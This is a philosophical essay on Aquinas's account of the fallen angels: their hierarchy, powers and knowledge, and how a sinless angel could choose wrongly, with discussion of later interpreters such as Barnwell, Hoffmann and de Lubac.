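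Medieval theologians arranged the angels in nine orders, and Aquinas asks in *The Ordering Of The Bad Angels* whether the demons still belong to them. If the glory of seeing God places an angel in an order, the demons never belonged. If grace does, they once belonged and fell away. If nature does, they belong to the same orders as before, because they have kept their natural gifts. Saint Paul could therefore write of struggling against "principalities" and "powers", which are the names of two of the orders. Aquinas does not apply the names "Thrones" or "Dominations" to demons, because the first refers to God's dwelling in the angel and the second to a kind of freedom, and neither suits a sinner.

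The lower demons obey the higher ones. Aquinas argues that a thing's actions follow from its nature, so a demon with a lower nature is also subject to a higher demon in what it does. Human beings are equal by nature, so their hierarchies need some other explanation. An objector doubts that proud beings could cooperate, and Aquinas agrees that the demons are not friends. He says they work together because they all hate human beings, just as criminals will obey a stronger criminal if it helps them get what they want. High rank does not benefit a demon, because doing evil is a form of misery and the demon in charge of the most evil is the most miserable.

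Demons can also talk to one another by making their thoughts known, but Aquinas denies that they can "enlighten" one another. By this he means showing someone a truth in a way that leads them towards God, which no demon wants to do. A clever demon also doesn't need to teach a duller one any natural knowledge, because every angel has known from the beginning everything its nature allows it to know.

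Aquinas holds that the good angels rule the demons, even demons who are naturally superior to them. Theologians commonly supposed that angels fell from every order, so there must be many such demons. But a good angel shares in the power of God's justice, which is stronger than any angel's natural power. So Lucifer could have kept all his strength and still have to give way to an angel who was always weaker than he was.

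### Wonders that are not miracles

In *Of The Assaults Of The Demons*, Aquinas says that demons cannot work miracles in the strict sense, which are things done outside the order of the whole of created nature. Only God can work these, because every creature's power lies within that order. But demons can do many things that people loosely call miracles because they are beyond human power and understanding. Human experts do something similar on a smaller scale when they astonish people who don't know how they did it.

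These wonders can be real. In the Book of Exodus, Pharaoh's magicians match Moses by producing serpents and frogs, and Aquinas believes the animals were real. He agrees with Augustine that the fire that killed Job's servants and the storm that killed his children were also real. *Of The Grace Of Miracles*, another question of the *Summa*, adds that the serpents and frogs were not real miracles, because natural causes produced them.

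The explanation comes from Augustine, and Lombard had quoted it at length. When God made the world, he placed hidden "seeds" in the elements, from which living things can develop under the right conditions. Demons know where these seeds are and how to make them develop, but they don't create the frogs that result, just as a farmer doesn't create a crop. Aquinas also shared the common belief that frogs and serpents can develop from rotting matter, so he thought a demon only had to speed up a natural process.

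A demon's power over matter therefore depends largely on knowledge. Matter does not simply obey it, so it has to find natural causes that will produce what it wants and bring them together, which it can do faster than any human being. Where no such cause exists, it can only create an illusion. It cannot turn a human body into an animal's or bring a corpse back to life, but it can make people think it has by working on their imagination and senses or by shaping a false appearance out of air. Its knowledge of human beings is also limited. Aquinas says that God alone knows a person's inward disposition and that the devil tempts people partly to discover it.

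Demons also need God's permission to use their powers. Pharaoh's magicians failed to produce the lice of the third plague. In the passage that Lombard quotes, Augustine sees no natural reason why spirits that could make frogs could not make lice, and he concludes that God stopped them. He illustrates the difference between a prohibition and a natural limit with a man who is able to walk but may be forbidden to, and who cannot fly even with permission. Augustine adds that human beings cannot work out which of a demon's limits come from its nature and which from God's prohibition.

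A demon's natural strength therefore can't be judged from what it manages to do. A demon that fails may have lost some of its power, or it may have kept all of it but lack permission to use it. Aquinas's claim that the demons kept their natural powers has to rest on his account of what an angel is, because no story about demons could confirm or refute it.

### What is still good in a demon

Aquinas regards everything the demons kept as good, including their existence, their life, their understanding and their desire for these things. Even the order among the demons comes from their good nature.

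Dionysius had mentioned the demons' desire to exist, to live and to understand. In *The Punishment Of The Demons*, an objector argues that because these are excellent things to want, the demons cannot be fixed in evil. Aquinas answers by separating what a demon does deliberately from what it does by nature. Its deliberate acts are always wicked, even when it says something true. But a demon does not decide to want existence or understanding, any more than a person decides to want to be happy. These natural acts can be good, and they are evidence that the demon's nature is good.

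Demons naturally desire happiness too, and Aquinas gives this as one reason for their sorrow. Augustine had taken the devil's pain as a sign of a good nature. Aquinas adds that being sorry for the sin itself would show some goodness in a demon's will. Demons are sorry only about being punished, which shows that their nature is good but their will is not.

Aquinas adds that a demon puts even its good natural acts to evil use. For example, a demon's understanding of storms is good, and so is its desire to keep understanding them, even when it uses a storm to bring a house down on Job's children.

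## Does losing a good will make the demons' intellect less reliable?

Augustine thought that losing a good will made the demons' intellect less reliable. He describes them as having knowledge without charity, and two chapters later he says they often make mistakes about the events of this world, while the good angels never do.

The demons are proud of their knowledge of material and passing things. The good angels care little for such knowledge because they love something far more beautiful, yet they know more about these things, and with greater certainty. They see in the divine Word the causes that determine what will happen, and they know God's will, which nothing can overrule. The demons can only guess at one changeable thing from another, using outward signs and their own plans.

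Augustine therefore connects goodness with knowledge, but mainly because an angel's goodness affects what it is in a position to see. A loyal minister who sits in the king's council will predict the king's decisions better than an exile who reasons just as well but never hears the discussion. Likewise, the demons in this chapter could be reading the signs well and still get the future wrong.

### Judging by nature alone

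Aquinas gives a narrower answer in *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, where he asks whether an angel can believe anything false. Human beings work out what a thing is by putting pieces together, and they sometimes combine pieces that do not fit, as when someone defines a creature as "a four-footed flying beast", though no such animal exists. An angel grasps in a single act what a thing is and everything that belongs or does not belong to it by nature. Aquinas concludes that no angel, good or bad, is ever wrong about a thing's natural properties.

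However, Aquinas thinks the demons can be wrong about what God will do with a thing, because its nature does not settle that. In one of his two examples, a demon sees a dead man and supposes that he will not rise again. The demon knows exactly what death does to a body and that no natural process will reverse it. If God intends to raise the man, the demon's conclusion is false, though everything it knows about dead bodies is true.

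In the other example, a demon sees Christ and judges that he is not God. It sees that he gets hungry and tired, and it correctly knows that human nature does not include being divine. Christians would agree, but they also believe that God joined a human nature to himself, so the demon is mistaken to conclude that this particular man cannot be God.

A good angel looking at the same dead man knows the same facts about him and, unless God has revealed it, does not know whether he will rise either. But Aquinas says that the good angels, because their wills are upright, judge what belongs to a creature only subject to what God ordains. The angel would therefore judge that the man will not rise by any natural power, and would leave open what God might do. The demon leaves out this qualification, so even if the two were equally intelligent and had the same evidence, only the demon would end up with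 a false belief.

### How pride gets into a belief

Aquinas explains the role of the will more fully in *On Evil* (translated by Richard Regan, 2003). He argues that a false opinion is a defective act, and that a defective act must come from a defect in whatever produces it. A mind can be defective only where it still has something to acquire. Angels already have all their natural knowledge, and they are as secure in it as humans are in first principles, such as that a whole is greater than any of its parts.

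Demons can be mistaken about what God does beyond nature. A good angel may simply lack this knowledge, but a demon may form a false opinion because its proud will makes it judge things beyond its understanding.

On this account, the will can influence a belief only where the evidence leaves the question open. A demon sees what fire is, so it cannot persuade itself that fire is cold. But it can persuade itself that a dead man will stay dead, because nature makes this likely without guaranteeing it.

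Aquinas further limits the demons' false beliefs about God to what God does in creatures. He says they fail to reach God's essence rather than misjudge it. They can also be right about supernatural matters, even unwelcome ones. An objector cites Gregory the Great to argue that the devil expects his punishment to end. Aquinas answers that the devil knows it will last for ever, because not knowing would make him less unhappy, and that he only encourages people to think otherwise.

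In the same article, Aquinas discusses the half of Dionysius's sentence that he left out of the *Summa*, which says that the demons' sight is blunted. He says that demons perceive their natural gifts, but not in relation to the higher goods, from which they turn their attention away. He therefore takes Dionysius to mean that the demons have something like closed but undamaged eyes.

Aquinas still has to explain the failed predictions that made Augustine call the demons unreliable. In the next article of *On Evil*, he says that to know a future event in its cause is to know the cause's present inclination. A demon that sees a storm gathering knows this inclination without error. It goes wrong only if it concludes that the storm will certainly arrive and God then prevents the storm.

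Human choices show that "supernatural matters" is too narrow a description of where demons go wrong. Aquinas says that demons cannot know these choices from natural causes and have to rely on long experience, which gives them only probable knowledge. A demon could therefore know everything about human nature and still be wrong about whether a particular man will take a bribe tonight, even if nothing supernatural happens. Aquinas can still say that the demon made no mistake about human nature.

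### The demons and the crucifixion

The most serious mistake that Christian writers attributed to the demons concerns the death of Christ. In 1 Corinthians 2:8, Paul writes that if the rulers of this world had known God's hidden wisdom, they would not have crucified the Lord of glory. Aquinas thinks these rulers may include the demons, who helped bring about the crucifixion by persuading human beings. He says in *The Punishment Of The Demons* that they were unsure who Christ was and did not fully know what his death would accomplish. Christians believe that this death freed human beings from the devil's power, so the demons contributed to their own defeat.

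*On Evil* includes a story from a medieval commentary in which the devil works for Christ's death and realises too late that it will cost him his power over the dead. He then tries to save Christ through Pilate's wife, who in Matthew's Gospel warns her husband to leave Jesus alone. An objector points out that the devil must have been wrong either before or after he changed his mind. Aquinas replies that the effect of Christ's death was a supernatural matter, about which the devil could be wrong.

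The demons also changed their opinion of who Christ was. In a later part of the *Summa* (in English at New Advent), Aquinas says they first decided he was not the Son of God because they saw him hungry after his fast. When they saw his miracles, they began to suspect he was. This looks like a fairly sensible response to mixed evidence.

In his commentary on 1 Corinthians, *Super I Epistolam B. Pauli ad Corinthios*, Aquinas also says that the demons had only conjectures. He says something similar about the human leaders who opposed Christ, but adds that envy and a desire for their own glory obscured what these leaders had guessed. He does not add this about the demons, so the commentary gives less support than *On Evil* to the idea that pride distorted the demons' judgment.

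Later theologians argued about how such intelligent beings could have been unsure whether Christ was God. The twentieth-century Jesuit Daniel Saunders, in *The Devil and the Divinity of Christ*, follows the dispute from the Fathers to Cajetan, a sixteenth-century commentator on Aquinas. Cajetan thought that Christ's miracles showed God's power at work without proving that the man who performed them was God, and that Christ's claims about himself could have been metaphors. On this explanation, an honest observer might have been unsure too.

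Cajetan also blamed the devil's pride, which kept him from believing that God would raise human nature above the nature of angels. Finally, Cajetan appealed to providence, saying that God kept the secret so that nothing would interfere with the redemption.

Two Jesuit theologians, Francisco Suárez and Francisco de Toledo (Toletus), thought the evidence was much stronger than Cajetan allowed. Suárez pointed out that the devil knew the Scriptures, heard Christ say he was one with the Father, and saw him work miracles to support the claim. Toletus added that the devil knew God would never use a miracle to confirm a lie. Saunders agrees, and argues that the demons knew who Christ was but not what his death would do. Gregory the Great had held much the same view. He compared Christ's human nature to the bait that attracted the devil, and his divinity to the hook that caught him.

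If Saunders is right, the crucifixion is weak evidence that a bad will makes a mind less reliable, because God had hidden a fact from the demons. In Cajetan's account, the devil reasons plausibly that killing Christ will defeat the Messiah if Christ is only a man, and will be at least one victory over God if Christ is God, in which case the devil can wait to see what happens next. He overlooks the possibility that Christ's death will defeat him, but he had no natural way of knowing that it would.

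Cajetan thinks the devil hated God enough to attack Christ even if he knew who Christ was. Only self-love would have held him back, if he had known that he would lose. The demons would then have wanted to kill Christ out of hatred, and their plan would have failed because they were wrong about the consequences. Saunders follows Gregory in thinking that hatred had a further effect. He thinks the chance to hurt God in a human body so absorbed the devil that he sometimes treated Christ as a mere man, despite knowing better.

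### Belief without love

The demons' present beliefs suggest that their intelligence can also override what they want. In *Of Those Who Have Faith*, a question from the second part of the *Summa*, Aquinas considers the line in the Letter of James about demons who believe and tremble. He understands faith as assent to something one does not see to be true, so the will has to move the intellect to accept it.

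Aquinas says a Christian believes because the will is drawn to the good. But a person may also become convinced that a statement deserves belief without seeing why it is true. Aquinas imagines a prophet who predicts something and raises a dead person to life as a sign. A witness would recognise that God, who does not lie, was speaking through the prophet, but would still have to take the prediction on trust because the event had not yet happened.

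The demons believe what the Church teaches in this second way. They see many signs that the teaching comes from God, but they do not see for themselves that, for example, there are three Persons in one God. Aquinas says their natural sharpness of mind compels them to believe. They deserve no credit for believing, and they dislike how clear the signs are. A crooked accountant may be in the same position when he reads an auditor's report, since he understands the figures better than anyone else in the room and wishes they were different.

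The demons' belief does not make them any less malicious. In Aquinas's view, even the faith of a Christian who has fallen into serious sin is a gift of grace and includes some affection for the good, but the demons' faith includes none. *Aquinas on Faith and Charity* separates three parts of an act of faith: believing that there is a God, believing what God says, and believing *in* God as the greatest good and the goal of one's life. The demons lack the last of these, which belongs to the will.

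Aquinas's account of the demons' faith strengthens the case that Suárez and Toletus made. If signs now compel the demons to accept the Church's teaching, Christ's miracles might have compelled them to accept his. Cajetan would answer that the meaning of the miracles became clearer later, and Aquinas would answer that God let the demons know only as much as he chose. In either case the mistake was temporary. The Church teaches that Christ is God and that the dead will rise, so a demon in Aquinas's own day would presumably have believed both. Pride may make a demon judge too quickly when the evidence leaves room for doubt, but on this account it cannot stop the demon from believing when the evidence is strong enough.

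### Judging by affinity

Even a demon with all the right beliefs would lack the gift of wisdom. In *Of The Gift Of Wisdom*, Aquinas explains that a wise person judges things by their highest cause. An architect is wise about buildings in this sense, and someone who knows God and judges everything by God's standards is wise without qualification.

Aquinas describes two ways to judge correctly. Someone who has studied ethics can work out by reasoning what chastity requires. Someone who *is* chaste judges the same matters by "connaturality", an affinity with the thing in question. Suppose a married man begins writing long letters to a colleague. If he has only studied ethics, he may need to consider his motives, his promises and the likely consequences before deciding that he should stop, whereas if he is chaste, he might feel that something is wrong before he finishes the first page.

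A theologian can likewise reach true conclusions about God through study, and Aquinas says that this kind of wisdom can exist in someone guilty of mortal sin. The gift of wisdom, by contrast, comes from charity, which unites a person with God and so creates an affinity with divine things. Mortal sin destroys charity and with it the gift. Aquinas places the gift's cause in the will but its essence in the intellect, because judging is an act of the intellect.

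The demons' loss of charity is therefore also a loss to their intellect. They cannot replace the gift by thinking harder, because it depends on an affinity with God that comes from loving him. The loss also affects what they do, since the gift guides action as well as contemplation. A demon might still correctly explain what God wants from a creature, as long as the explanation did not depend on that affinity.

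Aquinas allows the demons a wisdom of their own. Anyone who turns away from the right end must adopt a wrong one, and a person who knows how to arrange everything around that wrong end is "wise" in the way that a skilful thief is a "good" thief. Aquinas calls this wisdom "devilish" when the end is some kind of excellence, because it imitates the devil's pride. A mind can therefore pursue a single end consistently even when that end is bad.

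### Has the intellect stayed whole?

Aquinas thinks that a demon without a good will can still know what things are, foresee what they will naturally do, plan, and recognise strong evidence that it would rather not see. It loses the wisdom that comes from charity and the restraint that keeps a good angel from judging beyond its knowledge. It also becomes worse at judging what to do. Aquinas says in *On Evil* that "some false practical knowledge" always accompanies a wicked will.

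Aquinas illustrates this with the devil, who does not think he has done evil, because he does not see his fault as evil. But Aquinas also says that demons know they have sinned, since otherwise they would have no pangs of conscience. A demon can apparently recognize that its rebellion was a sin and still not think it was bad to rebel.

A natural objection is that such an intellect is no longer whole. At least on Aquinas's account, the demons failed to recognise God when he stood in front of them. They are also wrong about whether their own rebellion was bad. Perfect knowledge of natural things, such as storms and frogs, doesn't seem to make up for these errors.

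Aquinas would probably reply that no angel could have known the supernatural facts by its own power. He says that sin "wounds" a mind's capacity for supernatural things but takes nothing from its essential nature. A good chemist who makes confident claims about ancient Greek history has not become worse at chemistry. Similarly, the demon's false beliefs about Christ show that it has judged matters it could not know by its own power, so they are not evidence that its intellect has weakened.

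This is a good defence of the demon's *power* to know, but it depends on Aquinas's view that an angel doesn't need to guess about natural things, so rash judgment can never spread to them. A chemist has to guess quite often, and a habit of overconfidence he picked up in Greek history might well affect his chemistry. Aquinas also accepts Aristotle's claim that falsity is the evil of the intellect. A demon's false opinions are therefore a fault in its thinking, even if its will is to blame for them.

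The defence works less well for practical judgment. Aquinas tries to limit the demons' practical errors to supernatural matters too, and this fits their original rebellion, in which they wanted supernatural happiness on the wrong terms. But demons also lie to people and kill them. Aquinas thinks that rational creatures know the basic principles of morality by nature, so a demon should be able to tell without revelation that it ought not to kill Job's children. If a wicked will always involves false practical knowledge, the demon that kills them has misjudged something it could know by nature.

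Aquinas can answer that the demon still knows the general principle and is wrong only about the particular act. He says that a will can fail to desire the good only if the intellect in some way misunderstands the particular thing chosen. The demon would then keep its natural knowledge of morality, but it would still think badly whenever it decided to do wrong.

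## If the will follows the intellect, how could an angel without error or passion choose wrongly?

A demon thinks badly whenever it decides to do wrong, and Aquinas can blame this on its wicked will. He cannot explain the first sin in the same way, because until then the angel's will was good.

### Three claims that do not fit together

The first sin is a puzzle because of three things that Aquinas believes:

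1. The will chooses what the intellect judges best.
2. Before the fall, the angels had made no errors, and they had no passions or bad habits to distort their judgment.
3. Some of the angels chose badly.

If the will follows the intellect and the angels were free of error and passion, then every angel chose what it correctly judged to be best, and none should have chosen badly.

Bowlin (1998), in *Psychology and Theodicy in Aquinas*, explains why an intellectualist would want to keep the first claim. We understand an action when we know what good the person saw in it. Without such a judgment, the will would move for no reason and its choices would be random. Garrigou-Lagrange defends a stronger principle in *The Angelic Will*, that nobody can prefer one thing to another without first seeing it, here and now, as better.

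This principle seems to threaten freedom. Bowlin's example is a traveller who intends to cross the sea safely. If three ships are equally seaworthy, he can take any of them. But if he decides that one is the best, his intention seems to leave him no choice but to board it. An angel that saw clearly which choice was best would be in the same position, and Franciscan critics later in the thirteenth century denied that such a will was free.

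The second claim is also hard to abandon. Passions need a body, and no bad habit could have come before the first sin. In *Of God and His Creatures*, Aquinas argues that no mind can be mistaken by nature about what is good. He compares false judgments to monsters in the physical world, which occur outside the course of nature. If an angel had begun with faulty judgment, the fault would have come from God. Aquinas compares this to a leg that limps from birth because it was badly formed. Nothing went wrong when God made the angels, so they could not have begun to act badly in the first instant of their existence.

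An objector in *On Evil* adds that confusion in an angel's mind would have to be either a sin or a punishment, and neither could exist before the first sin. In *Quaestiones Disputatae de Malo*, a separate translation of the article, Aquinas agrees that the angels could not have been confused, except perhaps after they sinned, but says they could have lacked knowledge about matters of grace.

Aquinas takes the third claim from the Book of Job, which says that God found wickedness in his angels. A philosopher who does not accept Job's authority could drop the claim, but Aquinas could not, because he believed there were demons. If they had not become evil by choice, God would have to have made them evil.

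In *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, an objector argues that the angels could not sin. We desire only what is good or seems good. The angels made no mistakes, so nothing could seem good to them unless it was. They could therefore desire only what was truly good, and nobody sins by desiring that. Aquinas replies that a person or angel can sin even in desiring something truly good.

### Wanting a good thing in the wrong way

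Aquinas says free choice can go wrong in two ways. A person may choose something bad in itself, such as adultery. This always involves ignorance or error, since otherwise it would not look worth choosing, so the angels could not have sinned this way. A person may also choose something good without following the rule that should govern it. Aquinas's example is someone who prays without regard to the order the Church has established.

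Suppose a monk goes into the garden to pray alone when his community's rule requires him to sing with the others in the chapel. He is right that prayer is good, but his choice is wrong because he has not considered the rule. Aquinas thinks the first angel to sin made a similar choice. It wanted happiness, which is good, but wanted to reach it by its own power.

Aquinas did not always describe the sin in this way. Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel*, an English version of a chapter by the twentieth-century French Jesuit Henri de Lubac, traces Aquinas's treatment of the question from the mid-1250s to about 1270. In his early commentary on Lombard's *Sentences*, Aquinas wrote that the angel could be mistaken about what to choose, because it might overlook something it should have considered. A few years later, in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, he no longer called this an error and said only that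 the angel failed to consider the higher good to which it should have directed its own good. De Lubac thinks the two answers are much the same in substance, but the change helps Aquinas with the puzzle, since an actual error would contradict the second claim.

A desire for something good can be wrong only if something beyond the desire sets a standard for it. Aquinas says that if a craftsman's hand were the rule for engraving, he could never engrave badly. God's will is like that hand, because no higher rule governs it. Every other will ought to follow God's, as a soldier's will ought to follow his commander's.

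In *On Evil*, Aquinas argues that it is not bad for a dog to be fierce, because a dog has no higher rule by which it should correct what it perceives. Human desires, he says, can go wrong in two ways, because reason ought to govern the senses and God's wisdom ought to govern reason. Angels have only intellectual knowledge, so their desires can go wrong only by failing to follow God's wisdom.

This lets Aquinas keep all three claims. The angel's will followed its intellect, which correctly presented happiness as good. Aquinas denies only the unstated assumption that a mind with no false beliefs must have considered everything it should.

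### How an angel could leave something out

Aquinas argues in *On Evil* that even a mind as powerful as an angel's cannot consider everything at once. Only God can, by knowing his own essence. An angel grasps at once only what falls under a single idea, so it has to think of other things one after another. These successive thoughts form their own kind of time, which the movement of the heavens does not measure.

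Aquinas divides the start of an angel's life into two moments. He argues that matters of grace differ more from natural things than natural things differ from one another, so an angel could not have begun by thinking about both at once. It first turned to what it knew by nature, including itself, and could not go wrong about that. Afterwards it could turn towards or away from what lay beyond its nature.

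According to Aquinas, an angel never needs to deliberate and can choose as soon as it understands, so haste does not explain its bad choice. Some theologians had argued that it must have needed time to deliberate before it could sin. Aquinas answers that people deliberate when they are unsure what to do, and that even they skip this step when they have mastered a skill such as handwriting.

Because an angel's thoughts come in succession, it need not think about everything at once. But Aquinas's account of the sin requires that, in the second moment, the angel thought about a happiness beyond its nature without considering that this happiness had to come from God. The monk can easily think about praying without thinking about the timetable, but it is less obvious that an angel can think about supernatural happiness without thinking about God's part in it, especially since Aquinas says that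 it already knew God as the author of its nature.

In his replies to objections, Aquinas suggests that an angel could overlook the rule because God is infinite, so the angel can know him without fully understanding how he governs the world. This makes the omission more believable, but it also makes it look more like ignorance, and an angel can hardly be blamed for leaving out what it could not understand. In the *Summa*, Aquinas insists that this kind of sin does not presuppose ignorance, only a failure to consider what the angel ought to have considered. The limits of the angel's mind can therefore explain why it was able to overlook the rule, but they cannot have forced it to do so.

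### The carpenter and his ruler

If the angel sinned because it did not consider the rule, that failure seems to be a sin too. It would then need its own explanation, perhaps an earlier failure to consider some other rule, and so on without end. Aquinas can't easily stop this regress by saying that the angel could not help it, because he says in *Of God and His Creatures* that only a voluntary act deserves blame and that weakness removes blame or at least reduces it. He therefore needs a failure that was up to the angel but was not yet a fault.

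In the first question of *On Evil*, Aquinas gives the example of a carpenter who ought to use a ruler to cut a piece of wood straight. If he cuts without it, the cut will be bad because he did not use it. But he does nothing wrong by not holding a ruler all day. He makes his mistake only when he starts to saw without it.

In the same way, Aquinas says, the soul has no duty to attend to God's law at every moment, and could not do so. Not attending to it is at first only the absence of a thought. It becomes a fault when the soul makes a choice without attending to the law.

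An objector poses a dilemma to Aquinas. If, before it sinned, the will lacked something it ought to have had, it was punished before it had done wrong. If it lacked something it did not need, the lack was harmless, like a stone's inability to see. Aquinas answers that what the will needs can change. The angel did not need to be thinking about the rule before it chose, but choosing created that need, just as the carpenter needs his ruler once he begins to cut.

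Aquinas also says we need not look for a further cause of the inattention. He thinks the will's freedom to act or not to act is enough to explain why it did not use the rule. He cites Augustine, who compared the defect in a sinful will to silence or darkness. Silence is the absence of sound, so nobody has to produce it.

The comparison helps Aquinas defend intellectualism. If every act of will follows a judgment, an angel could decide to ignore God's law only if it judged that ignoring it was best, and a sinless angel could hardly have judged that. But if the angel merely did not consider the law, it performed no act that needed such a judgment. The choice that followed had a reason, since happiness really was worth wanting.

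### Barnwell's objection

The French philosopher Jacques Maritain called this account one of Aquinas's most original philosophical discoveries. Barnwell agrees in *The Problem with Aquinas’s Original Discovery* that it is original but argues that it does not work. Aquinas needs a defect that the agent causes voluntarily and without blame, and Barnwell thinks that no consistent reading of the text supplies one.

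Barnwell considers two readings, both from the philosopher W. Matthews Grant. His own example is adultery, but the monk in the garden illustrates the difference just as well. On the first reading, the agent is not thinking about the rule at all, so it has not occurred to the monk that he should be in the chapel. On the second, the agent has the rule in mind but does not choose by it, so the monk remembers that he should be in the chapel and stays in the garden anyway.

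Barnwell asks what could make the forgetful monk responsible. Aquinas has already said that the monk was not to blame when he stopped thinking about the rule. When he kneels in the garden, he is still not thinking about it, and nothing prompts him to. He could have remembered if another monk had called out to him, but nobody did. Barnwell asks how he could have remembered in his actual situation.

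Barnwell argues that if the monk should have checked before he acted, then we must all check everything we do against every rule that might apply, which seems too much to ask. It would also make the monk's earlier inattention irrelevant, because he would have a duty to recall the rule when he acted, whatever he had been thinking about before. Or perhaps something about this particular act should have alarmed him. But if he could already see that it was wrong, he was considering the rule after all.

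The monk who remembers and stays in the garden is plainly at fault. But if "considering" the rule means choosing by it, Aquinas contradicts himself. He would be saying that failing to choose by the rule is not the fault, but that choosing without choosing by it is. Barnwell also tries a more generous reading, in which Aquinas means only that we need not use a rule when we have no opportunity to break it. For example, a man who thinks about the rule against adultery in the fifteenth mile of a marathon does nothing wrong by not using it then. This is true, but too obvious to explain how anyone comes to sin.

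Barnwell seems right that Aquinas did not intend the second reading, but his case against the first is weaker. Even if everyone must recall the relevant rule when they act, Aquinas still has a good reason to mention the earlier inattention. To stop the regress, he has to show that this inattention was not an earlier sin. The example of the carpenter does show this, because the carpenter does nothing wrong until he makes the cut.

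Barnwell's question about responsibility is harder to answer. Most people would partly excuse a monk who forgot, because human memory is unreliable and a warm garden is distracting. An angel has neither excuse. It has no body to distract it, it knows that its existence depends on God, and it is deciding about its own final happiness. A person can't reasonably be expected to check every action against every rule, but an angel could surely check this decision.

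However, the reasons for blaming the angel also make its failure harder to understand. A monk might forget, but it is hard to see why an angel with no distractions would not consider the one thing that mattered in the most important choice it would ever make. Aquinas answers that the angel was free not to consider it.

### Does freedom explain the choice?

Hoffmann defends an answer of this kind in *Aquinas and Intellectual Determinism*. He uses the fallen angels to test whether Aquinas thought the intellect determines what the will chooses, and concludes that Aquinas did not. All the angels acted for reasons, but some acted for an adequate reason and others for an inadequate one, and Hoffmann says nobody can fully explain why. Nothing settled their choices in advance, and in the end those choices depended only on the angels' freedom. He thinks the main features of this account also apply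 to human decisions.

Hoffmann (2020), in *Intellectualist Accounts of the Angelic Fall*, identifies two difficulties for the view that the will follows the intellect's judgment. One is how a mind that could not make a mistake came to have a defect in its thinking. The other is how the angels could have controlled their choices when they did not control what they knew. As he reads Aquinas, what an angel knows does not determine how it uses that knowledge, because the use depends on the will. Two angels could know the same things about God, and only one of them might use that knowledge when choosing.

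Hoffmann contrasts this with Godfrey of Fontaines, a slightly later theologian, who held that the object an angel knows causes its choice. Godfrey's theory explains more tidily why the angel chose as it did. But the angel did not choose what it would know, and Hoffmann finds that Godfrey never explains how it could then have chosen otherwise.

*Angelic Primal Sin* (*Gregorianum*, 2014) is less sympathetic to Aquinas. It starts from an idea considered by both Augustine and Albert Camus, that a person might act without any motive. In Camus's *The Stranger*, Meursault kills a man on a beach and can give little reason for it. Aquinas thinks some act of reason lies behind every act of will, which rules out a wholly senseless act. The article treats the angels as a test of this view, since explaining the sin of a purely intellectual being would strongly support it. It concludes that Aquinas fails,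 because the angel's non-consideration makes his account incoherent. It therefore questions whether intellectualism can help us understand more complicated agents, such as Meursault or Augustine.

That last inference is questionable. Human beings have the passions, habits and ignorance that the angels lacked, so Aquinas could be wrong about Lucifer and still be right about most human sins. The only human counterexample to his account would be a person who did wrong calmly, with full knowledge and no bad habits, and it is hard to be sure that there has ever been one.

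Aquinas does explain how an angel could choose badly without first believing something false, which at first seemed impossible. The monk in the garden shows that this explanation makes sense, since he believes nothing false about prayer and still chooses wrongly.

Aquinas traces Lucifer's bad choice to his failure to consider the rule, but does not explain why Lucifer failed to consider it when other angels did. To that extent, he only moves the problem from the choice to the inattention. He says that Lucifer was free to consider the rule or not. Barnwell observes, in reply to a related objection, that if it were enough to say that someone could have done otherwise, we could say this about the sin itself and leave out the inattention.

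Explaining the angel's sin as an omission still has some value, because it is easier to accept that an omission has no further cause than that a positive act has none. If the angel chose against its own best judgment, it would be acting against all the reasons it could see, and Aquinas would have to give up the claim that the will follows the intellect. But an angel that did not look further could still act on the reasons it did see.

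This explanation also gives the will more influence than the claim that the will follows the intellect suggests. If the angel's will affected what it considered, and its judgment depended on what it considered, then its will helped determine the judgment it followed. Garrigou-Lagrange similarly says that a choice always follows the intellect's last practical judgment, but that the will makes this judgment the last by accepting it. For example, a traveller can board only the ship he finally judges best, but he also decides when to stop comparing ships.

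Interpreters disagree about whether to call this intellectualism. Hoffmann does, but Bowlin thinks Aquinas never combined his ideas about the will into a single theory. In his view, Aquinas used Aristotle's intellectualism to describe ordinary human action and borrowed a kind of voluntarism from Augustine to explain how Adam fell. The angels had even less excuse than Adam, so if Bowlin is right about Adam, Aquinas's account of the angels may contain a similar mixture.

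Aquinas also has a reason to leave something unexplained. Suppose some fact about Lucifer's mind before the sin fully explained why he failed to consider the rule. God had made that mind only an instant earlier, and Lucifer had not yet done anything to make it worse. A complete explanation would therefore lead back to God, and Aquinas denies that God causes sin. To blame Lucifer, he has to end the explanation at Lucifer's will. A critic may find this unsatisfying, but a fuller explanation would undermine the rest of his account of the fall.

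### Could an angel have sinned without the offer of grace?

The sin Aquinas describes concerned a happiness that only grace could give. His followers disagreed about whether an angel could have sinned if God had never offered it anything beyond its nature.

Some of what Aquinas says suggests that it could not. He argues in *On Evil* that things can go wrong only where something is still unfinished. The angels had their full natural perfection from the moment God made them, and only the goods of grace were still to come. So the devil's sin must have concerned something supernatural. In the *Summa*, he adds that an angel can turn away from the love of God that comes from grace, but not from its natural love of God.

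Garrigou-Lagrange concludes that an angel probably cannot sin directly against the natural law, because it sees that law written in its own essence. It also cannot help loving itself, its own happiness and God as the author of its nature, because it finds nothing undesirable in any of them. He presumably means an unfallen angel, since demons lie and kill. By disobeying a supernatural law, the rebels also broke the natural law indirectly, because it requires creatures to obey whatever God commands. An angel with only natural goods to choose from therefore seems to have had no occasion to sin. John of St Thomas, a seventeenth-century commentator, had said outright that an angel considered in its purely natural state cannot sin.

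De Lubac argues that Aquinas never taught that angels were by nature unable to sin. Aquinas begins the *Summa* article on the angels' sin by saying that any rational creature, considered in its own nature, can sin, and that only grace can make it unable to. In his commentary on the *Sentences*, he goes further and says that even God could not make a creature that had free choice and was by nature unable to sin. Free choice includes the ability to hold fast to God or not, so such a creature would be a contradiction.

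Aquinas also answers an objection based on the stars, which medieval astronomers believed never strayed from their courses. The objection is that if angels are higher than the stars, they should be at least as reliable. Aquinas replies that the stars have only natural movements, whereas angels also act by free will. He says in the *Summa contra Gentiles* that things without a will need something else to direct them to their end. On his view, the perfect regularity of the stars is a sign that they are lower than the angels.

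De Lubac thinks the later commentators went wrong by imagining two separate destinies, one natural and one supernatural, and asking how an angel would behave if it had only the natural one. In his reading, Aquinas never considered the natural destiny by itself. A created spirit cannot simply settle down to enjoy its own nature. It must either turn to God as he is in himself or refuse to, and it can always refuse. De Lubac credits even Suárez, whom Garrigou-Lagrange criticises for departing from Aquinas on the will, with understanding Aquinas correctly on this point.

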